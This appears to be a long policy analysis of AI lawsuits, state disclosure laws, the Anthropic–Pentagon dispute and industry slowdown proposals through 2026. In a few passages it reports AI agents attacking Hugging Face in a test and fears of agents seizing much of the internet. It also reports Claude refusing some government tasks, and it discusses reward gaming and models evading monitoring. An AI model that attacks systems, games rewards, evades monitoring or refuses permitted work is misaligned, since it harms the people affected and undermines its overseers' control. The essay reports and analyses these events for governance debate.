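Since January 2026, the California law AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including where the datasets came from, how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

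The law requires companies to disclose much less than a plaintiff can get in discovery. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on one of her drawings. The summary required by the law might give her the name of a dataset and the period when xAI collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

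xAI argued that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It also argued that publishing the summary would destroy its trade secrets, and that the Fifth Amendment forbids a state to take property, including secrets, without paying for it. In early March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues.

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. States may regulate commercial speech more freely than political speech. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to change Grok's answers by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal replied that the talk of bias came from a labour federation that had supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested that aim.

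He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had offered generalities about the industry instead of explaining what was distinctive about its own data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that no developer could comply without revealing its secrets. xAI has a better argument about timing, because the law covers models released before it passed, and their developers had no warning when they chose their data.

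xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California told the court in July that the law served an important interest in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. At the hearing on November 18 the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and brought up recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

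AB 2013 is a weak law because it has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. The appeal matters more for how it could affect SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which also work largely by making developers publish information. A broad ruling for xAI on compelled speech would give companies a way to challenge all of them. A ruling for California would give them only limited protection, because the size and date of a dataset are plain facts, whereas SB 53 makes a company explain how it judges catastrophic risks, which a later judge might regard as opinion.

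### Colorado, Minnesota and the federal task force

Colorado's law, SB24-205, went further than disclosure. It covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and healthcare. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and businesses using the systems would have had to assess their effects every year. On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block the law before it took effect on June 30.

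According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI said the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok to fit the state's idea of fairness. This looks overstated, because the law's duty of care applied to AI used in important decisions, and a score that ranks job applicants is less obviously speech than a chatbot's answer. But the judge in Megan Garcia's case left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. If a court accepted xAI's argument and ruled that it is, states would find it harder to regulate chatbots.

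xAI's other main argument concerned interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily. xAI objected that the law reached any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. That is true of many ordinary product rules. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farms in other states produced nearly all of it.

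Two weeks after xAI sued, the US Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to guard against unintended discrimination but exempted AI used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, called this its first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle as diversity fight*.

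The department's move fitted a wider campaign against state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them. The order suggests arguing that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. Preemption is hard to argue without a federal AI statute, because an executive order alone cannot override state law. That may be why the department relied on equal protection in Colorado.

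*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, although a new proposal from the Trump administration still singled it out. Nobody can say how much the lawsuit contributed to the repeal. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed the law reluctantly in 2024 and had worried ever since that it would drive technology companies away. But a legislature that already doubts a law has less reason to keep it if the state must also defend it against xAI and the federal government.

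In August the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The administration has said that it wants one national framework instead of many state laws. If it wins such cases before Congress passes one, companies will have no national framework in place of the blocked state laws.

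### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI aimed its subpoenas at people who had campaigned for AI regulation and against its restructuring. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them in Musk's lawsuit, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They ranged from the San Francisco Foundation, a large charity, to The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston.

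*OpenAI #15*, by the commentator thezvi, attacks the subpoenas and reproduces all nine requests that OpenAI made to Encode, a nonprofit with three staff that had worked on SB 53. Most of the requests asked about Musk, Meta or Musk's bid to buy OpenAI. OpenAI also wanted the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates, and every document Encode held about OpenAI's governance. The seventh request covered all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". A sheriff's deputy delivered a copy to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home while the legislature was still debating the bill. OpenAI reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about two other California bills.

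The recipients described several kinds of burden. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said that every insurer he approached refused to cover The Midas Project against legal costs, and that at least one cited the dispute between Musk and OpenAI. His group had raised less than $75,000 the year before. It had also published research based partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Full compliance would have given OpenAI the records of those conversations, and people who fear exposure are less likely to talk to a watchdog.

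OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a routine step. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind its critics. He added that demands for "all" documents were standard because the two sides' lawyers then negotiate them down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards.

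Kwon's argument was partly sound. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing it, so evidence that he was secretly paying its critics would have been relevant. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the nonprofits, conceded this. But he said that Encode's brief had already disclosed who funded it, and that three of the other groups had filed no brief. OpenAI could have asked each group whether Musk had funded it or coordinated with it, a question Johnston said he would gladly have answered.

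No judge seems to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. Under federal rules, someone who isn't a party to a lawsuit can refuse a subpoena for documents by objecting in writing, and the party that wants the documents must then ask a judge to order their release. Encode objected to handing over its private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied, and discovery later closed.

The court did restrain OpenAI in the wider case. On August 29, 2025, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery for the time being into Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and Meta's possible role in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The judge had earlier allowed some of this discovery but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain.

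It is hard to know whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee thought it plausible that the company had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. A subpoena costs little to send, but responding to one can take up weeks of a small organisation's time. OpenAI's subpoenas arrived while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to accept its restructuring, and several recipients were trying to influence that decision. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

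Encode and The Midas Project kept criticising OpenAI, and SB 53 became law. But both groups had unusually determined leaders who found legal help. A group that dropped its campaign after receiving a subpoena would have had good reason to keep quiet about it, so the known cases probably understate how much subpoenas deter critics. Courts could reduce this deterrent effect by making a company pay an outsider's legal costs when the company's demands are much too broad.

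### xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI

xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through employees who had left xAI. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit in February 2026 but gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because it should have investigated properly before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The court dismissed the case for good in June, and xAI is asking the Ninth Circuit to revive it.

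The public has gained almost nothing from this case so far. The complaint was inadequate, so the court never tested any evidence about how either company works. A trial might have revealed how well a frontier developer guards its code. That would have been useful to know, because a spy could steal for a foreign government anything that a departing engineer can take to a competitor. But xAI sued to protect its own business, and winning would not have required either company to make its models safer.

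Such suits can also do harm, because an engineer who sees colleagues caught up in litigation may well hesitate to change employers. OpenAI called xAI's request for more time an attempt to "bully" former employees, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuit concerns how much say a developer may keep over the government's use of its model. Lin, who also heard this case, recounts the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two reached an agreement worth up to $200 million.

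That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

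Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. It filed both cases on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

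| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Claude was a risk | No more than any other AI model | Yes, because Anthropic could train limits into it |
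| Whether the procedure was fair | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and could respond |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | The designation stands |

#### Why the judges disagreed

Lin thought the government's conduct had undermined its case. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. By the time Lin ruled, the government had also conceded that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once the department was running it. The government's remaining reason was that it could no longer trust a company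 that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism was unlawful retaliation.

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious, refusing in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government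 users.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed partly about timing. Lin focused on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, every AI supplier is a potential risk, because they all train their models. The majority's stronger argument was that Anthropic, unlike most suppliers, had openly refused to support certain lawful uses.

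The evidence that Anthropic would act on this through training is weak. Lin found that the two restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing in the department's version of Claude. One of the refusals the government relied on involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

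Each court's view of the department's motive has some support. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, not Amodei's essays and interviews, which favours Katsas's reading. But a department that only wanted a more cooperative supplier could have hired one without stopping contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, which favours Lin's reading. The D.C. Circuit upheld a designation narrower than the measures Lin struck down, so the two rulings conflict less than they first appear to.

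On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the government needed to win only once. In the meantime, contractors that rely on Claude for federal work still risk breaching their contracts.

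#### A safety limit or a private veto

Anthropic's supporters say it refused to sell its product for uses it considered unsafe. Some had no obvious reason to help it, including employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief on its side in a personal capacity, and retired senior military officers, who did the same. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, argued that Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

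Others see a private company trying to overrule elected officials. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over how the military lawfully uses technology that its missions depend on. This objection deserves more weight than Anthropic's admirers usually give it, because the public did not choose Anthropic's limits and cannot hold the company to them. Anthropic could drop them at any time, and it has already weakened its commitment to pause dangerous development.

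But Thayer's objection justifies changing suppliers better than it justifies a blacklist. Lin agreed that the department could buy AI from any company it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The "public control" at issue was also quite narrow, because Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" in a memorandum and Congress had not voted on whether AI should select human targets or sift through Americans' data. A statute on either question would bind the department and every supplier, leaving much less to be settled by contract.

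The public did at least learn about such contracts from the case. The government had to file three months of emails between Amodei and a senior defence official, including draft terms. Lin's order also shows that Anthropic's policy for defence users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company was therefore much less opposed to military work than either side's public statements might suggest.

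If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, other developers will have to consider it when deciding what their models should refuse to do. A company that wants defence contracts would be safer if it trained its models to have fewer restrictions, or at least didn't talk about them. Either choice would make it harder for outsiders to learn what a model's limits are.

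## Public disputes among AI leaders

AI leaders also accuse one another on social media and in essays and interviews, where nobody answers under oath and no judge decides who is right. These disputes can draw public attention to a danger and reveal facts that a company would rather hide. But they also let each side dismiss criticism as rivalry, and they may make it harder for competitors to agree on shared rules. The disputes since 2023 have attracted enormous attention but revealed much less than lawsuits have. Personal hostility has hindered agreement less than one might expect. By December 2026 the heads of the leading American developers had said that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, yet no binding rule required any of them to slow down.

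### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company and did not answer to shareholders, so in principle it was well placed to hold him to account. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

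The directors had given the public no examples of what Altman had done. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares might have collapsed. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company together without him.

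Sutskever explained much more in an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the other three directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited for a board less friendly to Altman. Most of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. He had not shown Altman the memo because he feared Altman would make the matter disappear. At the 2026 trial, Toner and McCauley described their own concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

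The testimony makes the directors' worries look more serious, but it also makes their procedure look worse. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, requires the person to explain himself before the forum judges him. The board judged Altman on evidence he had not seen, then refused to explain its judgment to the staff and investors who could reverse it. If the board had put specific accusations to him and published his answers, it might still have lost, but employees could have weighed those accusations and answers against their loyalty and their shares.

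A law firm hired by the new board later reviewed the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The public learned of the memo about two years after the crisis, because Musk had sued.

### Musk and Altman outside court

Musk and Altman have insulted each other in public for years. In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT over other AI apps in its App Store. Altman replied that Musk reportedly manipulated X, his social network, to help his companies, and challenged him to swear he had never done so. In January 2026 Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, citing deaths that others had linked to it. Altman answered that more than 50 people had reportedly died in crashes involving Autopilot, the driver-assistance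 system from Musk's company Tesla.

Each man had raised a serious question about a product that millions of people use. Neither had to answer the other's question, and each could easily avoid it by making an accusation of his own. Lawsuits had already been filed over the deaths linked to ChatGPT, so Musk drew attention to them but added no evidence. In court, by contrast, lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes and made him explain them.

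### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic used to work at OpenAI, and the two companies compete for the same customers. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the arrival of advertising in chatbots, and Altman called Anthropic's advertisements dishonest. That dispute was more about marketing than safety, but a much more important one began later that month.

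On February 27, hours after the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. Altman said the agreement protected the same principles that Anthropic had tried to defend. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that OpenAI's account of the deal was false, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. Users and some OpenAI employees also criticised the contract. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added terms against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

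This is probably the clearest case of a public dispute leading to an enforceable change. Anthropic's refusal gave people a standard to compare OpenAI's contract against, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to meet it. But only OpenAI and the department can enforce the new terms, and they can amend them again. Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether the department complies.

### The charge of regulatory capture

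A company accused of recklessness can say that its critics want to hurt a competitor. A company that asks for regulation faces the charge that it wants rules its competitors can't afford. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, soon after the company supported California's SB 53. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him as saying that its "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing. He said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and backed a state law only because Congress had not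 acted, and that simple rules with thresholds could protect small companies. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, an Indonesian-language report.

Anthropic has the better argument on SB 53 itself. The law's revenue threshold puts its heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic and spares almost every start-up. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to support the bill publicly.

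Sacks returned to the subject on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". Their companies led the field, he wrote, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel and to replace product liability with a regulatory approval process. He also denied that METR, the evaluation group Amodei had proposed as an inspector, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’* reports that he told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic could make advanced AI safe or let someone else run the company.

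Amodei's second essay, in November, rejected some of what Sacks had accused him of wanting. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to go further than Congress in most areas. A company seeking a comfortable federal regulator would be unlikely to support these positions, because they would leave it exposed to state laws and jury trials.

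Sacks's doubts about who would do the inspecting are harder to dismiss. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, also fund AI safety groups. It argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than small ones, and that the competitor with the most to lose is Meta, whose openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Amodei's plan exempts small companies, but it would still burden developers close behind Anthropic.

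METR has at least published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. In November it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But he acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, partly for commercial reasons, which made METR's work harder to check. A regulator that chose the evaluators and decided what they could publish would answer Sacks better than Anthropic can.

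### Employees who left and outsiders who signed

People who quit a frontier AI company are harder to accuse of protecting its profits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post drew 165 million views. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported that another employee, Jon Benton, had recently left after warning that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Some of Coxon's former colleagues then publicly agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe.

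Critics soon looked for a hidden interest here too. The Townhall columnist noted that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund that directs Tallinn's giving. Coxon had also once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. These connections may help explain why the post spread so quickly, but they are not evidence of whether Coxon was right. The columnist also pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, which does affect how much weight to give his warning. The warning was also mostly a judgment about the industry's future, which outsiders could not check against any document.

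David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, probably knew more about what his company had done. By early October he had quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The public could not tell from this exchange which safety reports, if any, had left something out, but a resignation like Robinson's can show investigators with subpoena power whom to question. Alabama had already demanded the names of OpenAI employees who had raised concerns about testing.

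On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

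The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the statement was hard to dismiss as the work of one faction or competitor. They could also agree on what was wrong with Anthropic's description of itself without agreeing on what Anthropic should do. The statement relied mostly on things Anthropic had already said or done in public, so it put pressure on the company more than it gave readers new information. It came just before Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead.

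### Rivals agree to slow down

The events of autumn 2026 suggest that hostility did not prevent cooperation. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist.

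Amodei took up the phrase on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed a plan with three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
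- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called Amodei's essay the right path forward and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because models can cause harm before they are released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, partly on a model OpenAI had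 not released.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times newspaper called the slowdown an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei later credited the White House with taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed a White House accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Musk, Amodei and Brockman among the signers. Four months earlier, Musk was asking a court to remove Brockman from OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, to have an internal team and an independent outsider check the monitoring, and to have a board committee oversee the results. They also agreed to meet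 regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

Competition and law seem to have been bigger obstacles to a stronger agreement than personal dislike, and both would remain even if Musk and Altman reconciled. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its competitors. Companies that privately agree on how fast each will develop its products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to arrange or at least permit the talks.

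### OpenAI and Anthropic argue over a speed limit

A limit on AI progress needs a way to measure progress. On November 22, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a test text of N tokens,

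log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

OpenAI tested how well its models predicted a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At around 0.76, models began consistently solving long-standing open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

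Pachocki wanted companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and to cross it only after meeting a specific goal for monitoring their models. Altman and Brockman supported the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and that its September pause in training had hurt it competitively.

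Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that the score covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language report, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The index in the last column combines many tests of a finished model's ability.

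| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. If they could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score by any means. He preferred a mix of measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring. He also suggested embedded auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

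Kaplan argues persuasively that perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. thezvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though they were released almost three years apart. But Pachocki had not proposed using perplexity alone, so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Someone would have to test every company's models on the same text, and neither company has said who would do this.

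This dispute has been more useful than most because each side answered the other with data. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, in many cases far fewer. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26, so most of those Claude models appear to fall below the threshold meant to identify the most dangerous systems. Legislators in California, and in the states that copied its approach, now have good reason to reconsider that threshold.

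### What the companies have to do now

Amodei (2026) gives his most detailed proposals for turning these ideas into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asks instead for legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, self-improving AI and the overall pace of development. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no numbers.

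Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The delay puts the company at a real disadvantage in a close race, but Anthropic can end it at any time. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

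Thezvi welcomed the promise about evaluators but wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access an employee has, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. That excuse may be reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can demand a fuller explanation, decide whether the excuse is good enough, or penalize them if it isn't.

Existing law offers a partial way to make such promises binding. Anthropic and OpenAI could write the evaluators' access, or a waiting period, into the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to follow. They have little reason to do so, because California could then fine them for breaking the promise. As thezvi notes, Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework alongside its own safety policy, and only the framework is enforceable under that law.

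## Whether lawsuits and disputes take attention and resources from governance

Legislators, officials, campaigners and company staff all do work to turn voluntary promises into law, and many of them are also busy with lawsuits. Critics of litigation think it uses up effort that could produce better rules. The resources in question are companies' money, executives' time, the staff of attorneys general, nonprofits' work, press coverage and lawmakers' time. Companies have published figures only on the money, and these suggest that lawsuits cost the leading developers little compared with their revenue. How much lawsuits use up the other resources is largely guesswork. There is also fairly good evidence that lawsuits have helped to bring about some laws, including one on chatbots.

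### Legal costs in the companies' filings

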